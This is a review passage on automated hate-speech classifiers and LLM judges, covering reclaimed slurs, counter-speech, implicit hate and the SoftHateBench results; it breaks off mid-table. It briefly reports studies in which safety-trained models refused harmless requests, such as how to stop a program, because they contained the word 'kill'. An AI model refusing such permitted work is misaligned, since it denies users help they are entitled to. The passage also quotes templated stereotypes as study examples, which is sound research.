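Some LGBTQ people use mock insults to build solidarity and prepare one another for hostility. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) argues that automated tools can misclassify this "mock impoliteness" as an attack. In the study, some drag queens' Twitter accounts received higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts.

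The comparison does not give a false positive rate. A drag queen may get a high score because of friendly insults, and a white nationalist may get a low one because of politely worded racism, but an account's average score cannot separate these two errors. A drag queen's account may also contain real abuse.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured errors on individual posts. They searched three million tweets by about 3,000 users who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and selected tweets that possibly used slurs harmlessly but had received high scores from an existing toxicity classifier. They made 109 templates from these tweets and filled each one with eight different slurs in turn. The wording is therefore mostly natural, but the researchers chose cases that were likely to produce false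 alarms.

Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged the sentences, with two assigned to each. They considered 15.5% of the sentences harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and 82.4% if the author was an outsider. Part of this difference comes from the definition they used, because nine of its eleven criteria apply only to outsiders. Even so, it shows that the identity of an unseen author can change the label of an identical post.

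Dorn's team tested three large language models, first with only the definition and text, then with the author's group membership and four worked examples. The table gives results for posts by group members.

| Model | Precision, text only | Recall, text only | Precision, with author and examples | Recall, with author and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 18% | 97% | 31% | 90% |
| Llama 2 | 19% | 90% | 40% | 78% |
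| Mistral | 24% | 65% | 32% | 28% |

Flagging every sentence would give a precision of about 15.5%, so GPT-3.5 did little better without information about the author. The added information and examples helped, but even with Llama 2, which had the highest precision, 60% of flags were wrong. Mistral's precision improved, but it missed most of the harmful posts.

The choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores when the model saw only the text, but no more than 5% of the variation in the human labels. This is direct evidence of keyword sensitivity, because the sentences otherwise used the same templates. The choice of slur mattered less as the prompts gave more context.

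Some posts show that the author belongs to the group, for example by following the slur with "some of us". Dorn and colleagues report that the models' F1 scores were especially low on 464 such sentences. But the published recall figures suggest that only 15 of these sentences were harmful, and F1 tends to fall when the class it measures is rare. A rough calculation suggests that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless sentences with these clues, compared with about 80% of all harmless sentences by group members. The model may therefore have used the clues somewhat, but far too little.

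### When the text does not identify the speaker

Many posts contain no clue like "some of us", so human readers also have to guess at the author's identity. *Qualitative analysis*, part of a 2026 student project, discusses a tweet complaining about "knotless braids" in language that could sound offensive. The human annotators took the hairstyle as a sign that the author was Black and read the complaint as a self-deprecating joke. Claude and Grok labelled it offensive. The annotators' reading is plausible, but the text does not prove that the author was Black.

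MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition, tested whether systems can recognise reclaimed slurs and whether an author's profile helps. The posts came from Twitter, with some of the English ones from Reddit. Five native speakers labelled each post, and the majority label was used. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) reports entries from 19 teams. Each score below is the average of the F1 for reclaimed posts and the F1 for other posts.

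| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Reclaimed uses | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Agreement between annotators (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best score from the post alone | 90 | 78 | 64 |
| Best score with the author's biography | 90 | 74 | not tested |

A system that labelled every English post "not reclaimed" would score about 48, so the best English result is a modest improvement on that baseline. Agreement between English annotators was also low, so some of the errors counted against a system may be reasonable readings of the posts.

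Despite the high Italian score, Ferrando and colleagues warn that systems may have learned which words tend to appear in reclaimed uses instead of how people reclaim slurs. In the Italian test posts, three related forms of one slur appeared 61 times in reclaimed uses and never in others, while "trans" appeared in 5 reclaimed and 451 other examples. A system could classify many of these correctly from the words alone. The organisers had also selected posts containing words such as "pride" and "rainbow", which may have provided further clues.

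Biographies helped less than the organisers expected. More than half of the entries that could be compared did worse with them, and the largest gain was about 3 points. Some teams found that generic biographies, such as "Music lover", added noise to their systems' input. Dorn's annotators showed that knowing the speaker's identity can matter a great deal, but a short profile often doesn't reveal it.

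Trying harder to infer identity creates a privacy problem. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained one part of their system to estimate whether a post's author belonged to the LGBTQ community. They state that nobody should use it to identify or expose people. In the competition, their system scored slightly below a simpler baseline that took the biography and post together as input. A platform that adopted this approach would be guessing at a sensitive trait for little apparent benefit.

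### Quoting hate to oppose it

Counter-speech raises a different problem because it may repeat someone else's hostile words. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Similarly, "[Group] are born greedy" makes a hateful claim, while "The claim that [group] are born greedy comes from medieval stereotypes" mentions that claim to reject it. A classifier that reacts to "born greedy" will flag both sentences.

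*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this distinction with pairs of hateful statements and replies. Experts wrote the replies, so they are not real platform posts. Across the whole study, which also covered misinformation, replies shared an average of 3.4 consecutive words with the statements they answered.

| System | Counter-speech wrongly flagged as hate | Hate missed |
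|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on implicit hate | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective (attacks on identity) | 21% | 33% |
| RoBERTa trained on hate speech | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

HateBERT flagged 24% of the counter-speech and 22% of the hate, so it did not distinguish between them. The other systems did better. The reported margins of error are mostly 5 to 10 percentage points, so the small gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 is unreliable.

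GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged 59% of HateCheck's counter-speech that quoted hate. The replies in this study were probably easier to classify because they usually explained their disagreement at greater length and seldom quoted a whole statement. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of the replies with quotation marks and 7% of those without. The percentages imply only two errors among seven replies with quotation marks, so they are only weak evidence that direct quotation is harder to classify.

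Gligorić and colleagues also asked the models to classify whether each text used or mentioned harmful language. GPT-4 mistook 20% of the hate-related mentions for uses. Across hate and misinformation together, it wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it had mistaken for uses and 5% of those it had correctly identified as mentions. This supports the idea that confusing mention with use leads to false alarms, although some replies may have been harder to classify in both tasks.

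GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of the replies to hate against Jews, 5% of those to hate against Muslims and 1% of those to hate against women. The researchers suggest that group names contributed to the difference. But they did not test the effect of changing only the names, so the stereotypes repeated in the replies may also have contributed.

A more detailed prompt reduced GPT-4's false alarms on counter-speech from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hate it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. In the prompt, the researchers explained the distinction between using and mentioning hateful language, stated that mentioning hate does not make a text hateful, and gave GPT-4 examples to reason through step by step. The improvement suggests that many of the errors came from how the model approached the task, not from an inability to understand the replies.

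There is less evidence on quotations in real posts. One real tweet in the student project accused somebody of collaborating with neo-Nazis on a documentary. Grok labelled it hate speech against Jews, although both annotators considered it an ordinary political accusation. The project reports no error rate for such posts.

### Offensive posts that are not hate speech

A platform might want to remove some of these posts even though they aren't hate speech. A children's site may ban all swearing, for example, and Surge AI accepts that a strict profanity filter can be useful there. But such a ban is a choice about civility, and the site would still be wrong to tell the author of a profane but enthusiastic album review that the post was hate speech.

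In Dees's sample, only 22% of the tweets labelled hateful were hate speech, but about 66% were either hateful or offensive. A platform that banned offensive language as well as hate speech could therefore defend removing about two-thirds of the labelled tweets. Removing the other third would be a mistake even under that broader rule.

Sap's study does not show how many errors would be acceptable under a civility rule. The 46.3% figure for African American English can include hateful tweets, so a platform might have good reason to remove some of the tweets counted. In the annotator experiment, people's judgements about what is offensive also changed when they thought about the speaker, which makes the number harder to determine.

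*xList-Hate* (2026) proposes a checklist that records whether a text contains a slur separately from whether its writer endorses hate. In one example, a sentence explains that a slur is derogatory, and the checklist records the slur but does not count the explanation as an insult. This separation makes the moderation choice clearer. A platform that bans slurs in every context could remove the sentence, while one that allows people to discuss or condemn slurs could leave it up.

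## Missed hate in ordinary or positive words

A classifier that reacts to slurs and swearing has few cues for detecting a hateful post that contains neither. Readers have to infer the hostility in such a post.

### What the reader supplies

A reader has to infer three things to see the hostility in "Our new neighbours are [group], so we've started locking the shed." The first is that the target is the whole group. The sentence is about one household, but the reason it gives would apply to anyone in the group. The second is the stereotype that [group] are likely to steal. The sentence doesn't mention theft, but "so" presents the neighbours' background as a reason for locking the shed, which makes sense only if the reader supplies that stereotype. The third is the conclusion the writer invites, that people should distrust [group] neighbours or keep them away.

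Small changes to the sentence remove the hostility:

| Sentence | Meaning |
|---|---|
| "Our new neighbours are [group], so we've started locking the shed." | Hostile |
| "Our new neighbours are away, so we've started locking the shed." | Harmless |
| "Our new neighbours are [group], so we've started learning their language." | Harmless |
| "Our new neighbours are [group]. We've started locking the shed because of the foxes." | Harmless |

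Every word of the hostile sentence also appears in at least one of the harmless ones, so no single word carries the hostility.

For *Latent Hatred* (2021), ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues asked annotators to write down the targeted group and the implied message for 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets. In one tweet, the writer called it strange that [group] seem to thrive only in white countries. An annotator wrote that this implied [group] can't survive without white people. The researchers then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to produce both answers from the tweet alone. On a 100-point measure of shared wording, its best scores were 84 for the group and 75 for the implied message. The group is easier partly because many tweets name it. The measure penalises correct answers in different words, so it may understate how well the model did.

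### The categories in Latent Hatred

ElSherief and colleagues collected tweets that American hate groups posted or shared between 2015 and 2017. To focus on implicit hate, they removed tweets that Davidson's classifier labelled offensive and any containing a word from two lists of slurs and swear words. The final dataset has 22,584 tweets. Only 3.2% of the hateful ones contain swearing, compared with 69.8% in Davidson's dataset.

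The researchers sorted the implicit hate into six categories, with 80 tweets left over. The last column shows how often their best classifier, a version of BERT, labelled test tweets from each category as harmless.

| Category | What the tweets do | Tweets | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement | Praise a hate group, its ideology or the power of the writer's own group | 1,269 | 36.3% |
| White grievance | Present the majority as the real victims of racism | 1,538 | 29.6% |
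| Stereotypes and misinformation | Link a group with crime or other faults, or deny historical atrocities | 1,133 | 23.3% |
| Inferiority | Imply that a group is worth less than others | 863 | 12.3% |
| Irony | Demean a group through sarcasm, humour or satire | 797 | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | Suggest that a group should suffer harm or lose rights | 666 | 5.5% |

The low miss rate for irony is surprising, because an ironic tweet's intended meaning differs from its literal one. The way the researchers built the dataset may explain it. They had found only 134 ironic tweets, 241 about inferiority and 57 threats, so they added more from two other datasets and from tweets that a BERT model had already assigned to these categories. They warn that tweets chosen by a model may be easier to classify and that the other datasets contain misleading clues. The three enlarged categories also have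 the fewest misses.

The next table compares classifiers at telling implicit hate from harmless tweets.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's classifier | 40 | 49 | 44 |
| Perspective | 50 | 61 | 55 |
| Support vector machine using words and phrases | 61 | 68 | 64 |
| BERT | 72 | 66 | 69 |
| BERT with extra paraphrased tweets | 68 | 73 | 70 |

About a third of the tweets were hateful, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 50. Perspective scored only slightly higher. Davidson's classifier scored lower, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers had used it to filter the tweets, which removed much of what it could detect. The other three models had the advantage of training on tweets from the same dataset.

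The support vector machine used only words and short phrases, yet it came within 6 points of the best BERT model. Tweets from hate groups probably contain many topic words that help predict the label even when no word is offensive. BERT seems to have used such words too. ElSherief and colleagues found that it flagged too many harmless tweets containing group names and associated discussions of diversity with white grievance. The model still relied on keywords even though slurs had been removed from the training data.

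The researchers also examined 100 hateful tweets that BERT had missed. In 25, the hostility depended on how the tweet presented a person or event, for example by naming the religion of three convicted criminals. Another 19 implied a link between two statements, as in "I like him and he's white". Others required the reader to understand idioms (17), irony (15) or common assumptions about society (11).

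### A second classification

In *Implicitly Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) treated an abusive post as implicit if it contained no word from a lexicon of abusive words. They read 500 such posts from each of five existing datasets, which ranged from 3,438 to 45,318 posts. The table gives average shares across the five datasets.

| Type | Example or explanation | Share |
|---|---|---|
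| Group as wrongdoers | "[Group] steal everything" | 15.0% |
| Other stereotypes | "Men should drive and women should cook" | 12.4% |
| Jokes | Often a question with an abusive answer | 8.7% |
| Calls for action | Demands that someone be punished | 2.8% |
| Dehumanisation | Describing people as animals, objects or diseases | 1.9% |
| Euphemism | "I'm not excited about your existence" | 1.8% |
| Rhetorical questions | Questions that make an abusive point | 1.4% |
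| Comparisons | "You sing like a dying bird" | 0.4% |
| Sarcasm | "It's always fun watching sports with a woman in the room" | 0.4% |
| Other abuse that requires background knowledge | "She still thinks she matters" | 16.8% |
| Unclear | Often posts that lack their image or link | 23.9% |
| Explicit abuse | Contains an abusive word missing from the lexicon | 14.5% |

More than a third of these supposedly implicit posts were either explicit or unclear. Some of the others are implicit only in vocabulary, since calling people animals is an open insult even without a slur. Yin and Zubiaga also use a keyword list to separate implicit from explicit abuse, and they acknowledge that this differs from how linguists define the terms.

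The shares also varied widely between datasets. Jokes made up 41% of the sample from SBIC, a collection of posts from Reddit, Twitter and other sites, but at most 2.5% of any other sample. More than 80% of the jokes in SBIC were abusive, and many took the form of a question followed by a short answer. About 94% of the posts that mentioned Jews were also abusive. A classifier could therefore detect much of the implicit abuse in SBIC from the joke format and the group name, rather than from the meaning of the joke or the stereotype behind it.

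Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder ran no detection experiments for that paper, but they did for the later *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach* (2022). They collected 2,221 short sentences from Twitter in which a group name comes before a negative verb. "[Group] terrorize the world daily" is abusive, while "[Group] despise terrorism" is not. Both contain a group name and a word about terror, so those words alone do not distinguish them. Five crowdworkers labelled each sentence, and 56% were abusive by majority vote.

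| Classifier | Abusive sentences caught | Other sentences wrongly flagged | F1, averaged over both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 65% | 41% | 62 |
| RoBERTa trained on Latent Hatred | 58% | 33% | 63 |
| RoBERTa trained on DynaHate | 98% | 80% | 66 |
| Rules based on grammar and meaning | 76% | 32% | 72 |
| One human annotator | 85% | 22% | 82 |

*Learning from the Worst* introduced DynaHate, a collection of posts written to challenge classifiers. The model trained on it caught nearly all the abuse, but only by flagging most of the harmless sentences too. Wiegand and colleagues explain that DynaHate's harmless sentences about groups are mostly positive, neutral, negated or reports of what someone else said. The training data therefore included few harmless sentences that simply state something negative about a group.

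The rules worked better. They flagged a sentence if it both described a habit rather than a single event and presented the group as wrongdoers or as holding views most people would reject, such as disliking peace.

### ToxiGen

Searches for hateful words miss implicit hate, so Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, generated it with GPT-3. They chose 13 minority groups and collected harmless sentences about each from news articles and blogs, and hateful ones from hate forums and Reddit. They gave GPT-3 several harmless or several hateful sentences about one group, and it wrote another in the same style. They read many of the results, added the best to their examples and repeated the process until they had 20 to 50 examples per group. For a small part of the dataset, they also steered GPT-3 towards sentences that HateBERT would mislabel.

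The result was 274,186 sentences, 98% of which contain no swear words or slurs. For every group, nearly equal numbers of sentences came from hateful and harmless examples, so a group's name barely helps predict the label, unlike in SBIC.

The labels are less reliable than human labels because they record which examples GPT-3 received, not what it wrote. In a test with 125 prompts, annotators agreed that 95% of the sentences labelled harmless were harmless, but judged only 68% of those labelled hateful to be toxic. Steering GPT-3 towards HateBERT's errors lowered the second figure to 40%. Steering often made a sentence less hateful as well as harder to classify.

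For a more dependable test set, three crowdworkers rated each of 792 sentences for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. They considered 30% harmful and 4% ambiguous. A majority of annotators took about 90% of the sentences for human writing. Nearly 95% of the toxic sentences also counted as hate speech.

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested HateBERT and the RoBERTa model from Zhou's study before and after training them further on ToxiGen. The table shows AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

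| Test sentences | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| SBIC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Latent Hatred | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Before the extra training, both models scored close to chance on every dataset. Afterwards they did very well on ToxiGen but improved much less on human-written sentences. GPT-3 generated both the training and the test sentences in ToxiGen, so the models may have learned some patterns in GPT-3's writing instead of how to recognise implicit hate in general.

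### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later classifiers are better, but they still miss a good deal of the implicit hate in these datasets. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues fine-tuned models that turn a text into a single vector, most of them built from large language models. One of these, NV-Embed, caught 80% of the implicit hate in Latent Hatred with a precision of 69%. The best BERT model in 2021 had caught 73% with a precision of 68%, although the two studies divided the tweets differently.

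The newer model also coped better with unfamiliar data. The scores below are F1 averaged over hateful and harmless posts.

| Tested on | NV-Embed trained on the same dataset | NV-Embed trained on Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 87 | 77 |
| DynaHate | 90 | 73 |
| ToxiGen | 87 | 85 |

The best earlier model trained on Latent Hatred scored only 64 on ToxiGen. NV-Embed still reacted to group names. It scored "They are stupid" at 0.41 and the same sentence with various group names at 0.53 to 0.69. Some increase is reasonable, because naming a protected group turns an insult into hate speech. But the model also tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people, which suggests it relied on the topic.

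Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash to label tweets from Latent Hatred without training it on thousands of them. Gemini scored 70 on the same kind of average. A small classifier trained on the dataset scored 72, or 75 when it also received background information written by Gemini. Gemini scored 26 at naming the type of implicit hate, while the small classifier scored 51.

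In *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 five labelled examples, and it classified 64% of the tweets correctly. Their own system, which sends different kinds of post to different methods, reached 70%. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4 are old models, so these results are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

Researchers still depend heavily on datasets from 2020 to 2022. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026), for example, describes tests on Latent Hatred, SBIC and DynaHate. Its hate category for SBIC and DynaHate also includes explicit abuse, so a high score on either doesn't necessarily show that a model recognises implicit hate. Newer datasets cover more languages. *ParsHate* is the first Persian dataset to distinguish strategies of implicit hate (it has three) and to mark posts that attack a group without naming it.

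### Positive words

Some hateful posts contain words that normally suggest goodwill. Flattering stereotypes phrase an old accusation as a compliment. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder give the example of calling Jews good at making money, and note that the same sentence about women would not be abusive. Benevolent sexism praises women in a way that limits them, as in "Women are too kind for politics". Sarcastic praise means the opposite of what it says. Wang, Tao and colleagues give the example of calling a woman "brave" for what she is wearing, although that remark may mock one person without attacking women as a group.

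A classifier can learn from its training data that ordinary or positive words are signs of harmless text. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 training posts are hateful, and that "kind" appears in 100 posts, of which only 2 are hateful. A logistic regression model with this word as its only feature would give it a weight of about −1.7. Posts with the word would score 0.02 and all others 0.10. A post that calls women "kind" as a reason to keep them out of politics would get the same score as a sincere thank-you containing the word.

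Real datasets may be just as one-sided. In their 2022 paper, Wiegand and colleagues examined 200 implicitly abusive posts from SBIC and found none with a positive or neutral tone. If the sample was representative, the true share of such posts is probably below 2%. Training on SBIC would therefore give a classifier very few examples of abuse phrased as praise. Positive wording may be that rare in hate speech, but annotators may also have failed to recognise hate phrased this way.

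Labels can add to the problem. DynaHate labels a sentence that calls Jews industrious as harmless. The label is defensible because the sentence contains no accusation, but the sentence still makes a flattering generalisation about a protected group. A classifier trained on such sentences may treat the remark about making money as harmless too.

There is little evidence that positive words cause misses. ElSherief and colleagues mention that BERT had trouble with tweets that praised something hateful, such as one calling a Nazi soldier "super cool". Wang, Tao and colleagues describe two more misses. One post hinted that a woman owed her promotion to her relations with male bosses. The other told the reader to "enjoy the new camp facilities", which the dataset labels as hateful because of the history of persecution in camps. The researchers blame words such as "promoted" and "enjoy", but they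 do not report rescoring the posts without those words. The system may instead have lacked the background knowledge.

Hartvigsen and colleagues asked annotators whether each sentence contained a positive stereotype, but did not report classifier results separately for those sentences. These studies therefore leave unclear how often classifiers miss flattering stereotypes or benevolent sexism.

### Disagreement about implicit hate

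A miss is an error only if the post is hateful, and people often disagree about that when the hate is implicit. In Latent Hatred, three crowdworkers labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hateful. All three agreed on 45.6% of the tweets, and at least two agreed on 95.3%. The higher figure is weak evidence of agreement, because a majority fails only when each worker chooses a different label. If the workers had picked labels at random in the proportions of the final labels, at least two would have agreed on about 95% of the tweets, and all three on about 35%.

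Three research assistants then sorted the 4,909 tweets labelled as implicit hate into the six categories. They rejected 756, or 15%, as not hateful. Even after several training sessions, their agreement on categories was only 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Crowdworkers had agreed on the category less than 30% of the time.

ToxiGen's annotators agreed somewhat more on a simpler question. All three gave the same answer (toxic, ambiguous or not toxic) for 55% of the sentences, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.46.

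Labels are less certain when annotators lack context. Brook and Markov cite a study in which annotators relabelled tweets from Founta's dataset after seeing the conversations around them. The share they considered abusive fell from 18% to 10%. The dataset covers abuse in general, but implicit hate depends on context at least as much as other abuse does.

Some disagreements are about politics or religion, and more context might not settle them. Wiegand and colleagues give the example "[Group] surrender to God's will", which an atheist might find insulting and a believer might not. They also describe sentences that could be either factual reports or prejudice, such as a claim that a religious group suppresses Christian life in Iraq. They accept that a single label may be wrong for such cases. One tweet labelled hateful in Latent Hatred says to "deport them as the law requires". Many people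 would call this an opinion about immigration policy, in which case a classifier that passes the tweet has not missed any hate.

The tweet came from the circle of a hate group, which makes a hostile reading more likely, but a classifier that receives only the text cannot use that information. If it learns to flag the sentence, it will also flag the same words from someone with an ordinary view about border enforcement. NV-Embed classified with very high confidence tweets that called for deportation, and it also raised false alarms on harmless tweets about immigration.

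Classifiers also miss hate that people recognise easily. HateCheck's annotators nearly always agreed, yet the early classifiers missed many of its sentences that insulted a group by implication. In the 2022 test by Wiegand and colleagues, one annotator's labels scored an F1 of 82 against the majority vote, while the best classifier trained on an existing dataset scored 66. The annotator had an advantage because their own vote counted towards the majority, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Disagreement between people can explain some of the recorded misses, especially on immigration and religion, but not most of the gap between classifiers and people on short, plain sentences.

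## Whether large language models read past keywords

Recent large language models do well on short test sentences. The four that Wang and Song tested on HateCheck in September 2026 had a balanced accuracy of 95% to 97%, so they clearly use more of a sentence than its slurs. But HateCheck's sentences are short and mostly blunt. Hostile arguments in polite language are harder to classify, and so are harmless posts about groups that are often targets of abuse.

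### From prompt to label

Most LLM classifiers use a general model with no training on posts labelled for hate speech. A developer writes a prompt that contains an instruction, the post, the answer format and often a definition of hate speech. The prompt in *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a project to generate training data for classifiers, is typical. It defines hate speech as content that expresses hatred or promotes violence against people on seven listed grounds, from race to disability, and asks for a one-word answer, yes or no.

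The model processes the whole prompt and gives each possible next word a number that reflects how well the word would continue the text. If a program compares only the numbers for "yes" and "no", the score is

p(yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

This is the logistic regression formula again, with z_yes − z_no as the total, so a difference of 1 gives a score of 0.73. In logistic regression the total is a sum of fixed word weights, but here it depends on the entire prompt, including the definition.

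When a service does not reveal these numbers, a developer can ask the model to state its confidence, or run the post several times with varied prompts and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, compared all three methods on Llama 2 7B, Mixtral and GPT-3.5. They measured how often a correct answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. On tweets from Latent Hatred, the best method reached only 64% to 67%. A platform that sent only the low-confidence posts to moderators would have missed many of these models' errors.

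A prompt can also ask the model to reason before it gives a label. If the model first writes "the author quotes this claim to reject it", that sentence becomes part of the text from which it produces the label. One prompt in the 2024 study asked for the label before the explanation, so the explanation could not affect the label.

Safety models work in a similar way, but their developers have trained them further to sort text into fixed categories of harmful content. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, has a category for hate.

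### What pretraining can add

A fine-tuned transformer such as BERT is also pretrained on general text, but it learns what counts as hate from a few thousand labelled posts. If those posts contain no polite accusations of theft, it has little chance to learn why "My neighbours are [group], so I lock the shed" is hostile. A large language model is trained to predict a far larger collection of text, including passages where people explain stereotypes, quote insults, and argue about what a remark implied. Representing the link between locking a shed and suspecting a thief helps the model predict such passages.

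A prompted model also does not need to learn the accidental patterns of a particular dataset, such as the link between "football" and abuse. *xList-Hate* summarises earlier research as finding that prompting reduces dependence on labelled posts and improves sensitivity to context, but that different models often classify the same text differently.

Pretraining can also add new forms of keyword sensitivity, because general text contains plenty of abuse next to group names. Developers then train models to avoid harmful output, which may make them overly sensitive to certain words. Zhang, He and colleagues mention earlier studies in which models refused to explain how to stop a computer program because the question contained the word "kill".

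### Hostile positions stated as reasonable arguments

In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested whether classifiers recognise a hostile position when the wording is calm. They took 4,745 hateful posts from existing datasets and restated the position behind each one in three ways. The plainest version names the group and combines a widely shared value with a claim about the group, as in "Groups that increase crime harm the community. [Group] increase crime in our town." The text leaves the reader to conclude that [group] should be expelled. The second version is vaguer about the group, and the third is vague about both the group and the hostility.

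The table shows the percentage of texts that the systems labelled hateful. The averages for the six general models are calculated from their individual scores.

| Systems | Original posts | Plainest version | Vaguer about the group | Vaguest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three BERT-type classifiers | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Three safety models | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| Six general language models | 89.8 | 61.0 | 41.3 | 30.1 |
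| All 12 systems | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |

The general models caught about two-thirds as many of the plainest restatements as they did of the original posts, while the BERT-type classifiers caught less than a third as many. This supports the idea that large language models depend less on hostile wording, but not that they ignore it, because even GPT-5-mini missed three in ten of the plainest restatements and half of the vaguest.

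The safety models did worse than the general ones, although their developers built them to find harmful content. Llama Guard 3 1B fell from 71.2% on the original posts to 16.5% on the plainest version and 0.6% on the vaguest. It is one of the smallest language models in the test, so its size may explain part of the difference.

Writing out reasoning did not guarantee better results. GPT-OSS-20B, which often reasons before it answers, caught 10.7% of the vaguest texts, compared with 42.0% for the smaller Gemma 3 4B. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Gemma may flag more texts overall, whether or not they are hateful.

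### How much of the fall is real

The way Su and colleagues selected the texts probably exaggerates the fall. They kept an original post only if at least 8 of 11 detectors flagged it, and several of those detectors were also systems they tested. They then removed restatements that two other classifiers scored as hateful. This made the original posts unusually easy to detect and the remaining restatements unusually hard.

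Some of the restatements may not be hateful either. Three annotators checked 500 examples of each version and decided by majority vote whether a reader could infer a hostile position. They decided that a reader could in 85% of the plainest texts, 76% of those vaguer about the group, and 64% of the vaguest. They could identify the group in 68% of the vaguest texts.

If the sample is representative, a classifier that agreed perfectly with the annotators would score 64% on the vaguest version, not 100%. GPT-5-mini scored 49.8%, so it would have caught between 22% of the valid examples, if it also flagged all the invalid ones, and 78%, if it flagged only valid ones. The 12 systems averaged 21.2%, so on average they would have caught at most a third of the valid examples.

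The main test also contains no harmless texts, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%. Gemma 3 4B scored higher than GPT-5-mini on the first three sets of texts, but perhaps only because it labels more text as hateful.

A smaller test did include harmless texts. The researchers reversed hostile positions, for example from restricting a group to welcoming it, and generated arguments for the new positions in the same way. They report only accuracy and an F1 score averaged over both labels, but the two error rates can be calculated from these if the set contained equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts.

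| Model | Accuracy | Hateful texts caught | Harmless texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.6% | about 50% | about 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.3% | about 25% | about 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.1% | about 11% | about 1% |

The calculated shares of hateful texts that the models caught almost exactly match the results for the vaguest version, which suggests that the researchers used that version here. Nearly all of the models' errors on these texts were failures to flag hate. However, an argument for welcoming a group is easy to recognize as harmless, so the test does not show how the models would treat a factual report on crime by immigrants or an ordinary argument for stricter border controls.

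The benchmark also covers targets that many definitions of hate speech leave out, such as political groups and social classes. GPT-5-mini caught 85% of the plainest restatements about gay and lesbian people but 20% of those about elites. HateCheck's definition, for example, does not count hostility towards elites as hate speech, so a model could reasonably leave it unflagged.

The texts do at least resemble real posts. Annotators who tried to tell 155 of them from 155 real posts that made similar arguments were right 57% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

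### Supplying the missing premise

A model may miss a hostile argument because it fails to infer what the argument implies, or because it infers this but still classifies the text as acceptable. To separate these explanations, Su and colleagues added the unstated premise to the text. In the example about crime, the premise is that [group] harm the community. Qwen3-4B then labelled 92.4% of the vaguest texts hateful, up from 23.0%. Adding the general rule behind the argument (for example, that people should control whatever causes harm) raised the share only to 94.2%.

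The researchers conclude that models fail mainly because they do not make the inference on their own. The result fits that explanation, but the premise is nearly the hostile conclusion itself. A classifier that detected only negative claims about a named group could flag "[Group] harm our community" without connecting it to the rest of the text. The experiment therefore shows that Qwen3-4B recognises the hostility when it is almost explicit.

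A stronger test would have the model write the premise itself before choosing a label, and would include harmless texts. If the model also supplied hostile premises for harmless arguments, the extra step would reduce misses but add false alarms.

### Harmless posts that mention groups

Some language models make the opposite error and flag harmless posts about groups. Zhang, He and colleagues tested their three models on balanced samples of hateful and harmless texts from Latent Hatred, SBIC and ToxiGen, after removing texts with profanity. They used five kinds of prompt, each with six labelled examples.

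The table gives results for four of the prompts on 1,200 tweets from Latent Hatred. In each cell, the first figure is the share of hateful tweets caught and the second is the share of harmless tweets wrongly flagged. The second figure is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between "A: Yes" and "B: No" | 76% / 32% | 69% / 43% | 100% / 93% |
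| Fill a gap with "hateful" or "neutral" | 69% / 25% | 93% / 63% | 100% / 99% |
| Give a label, then explain it | 72% / 26% | 61% / 33% | 81% / 51% |
| Give a label, then name the target | 66% / 22% | 84% / 56% | 81% / 53% |

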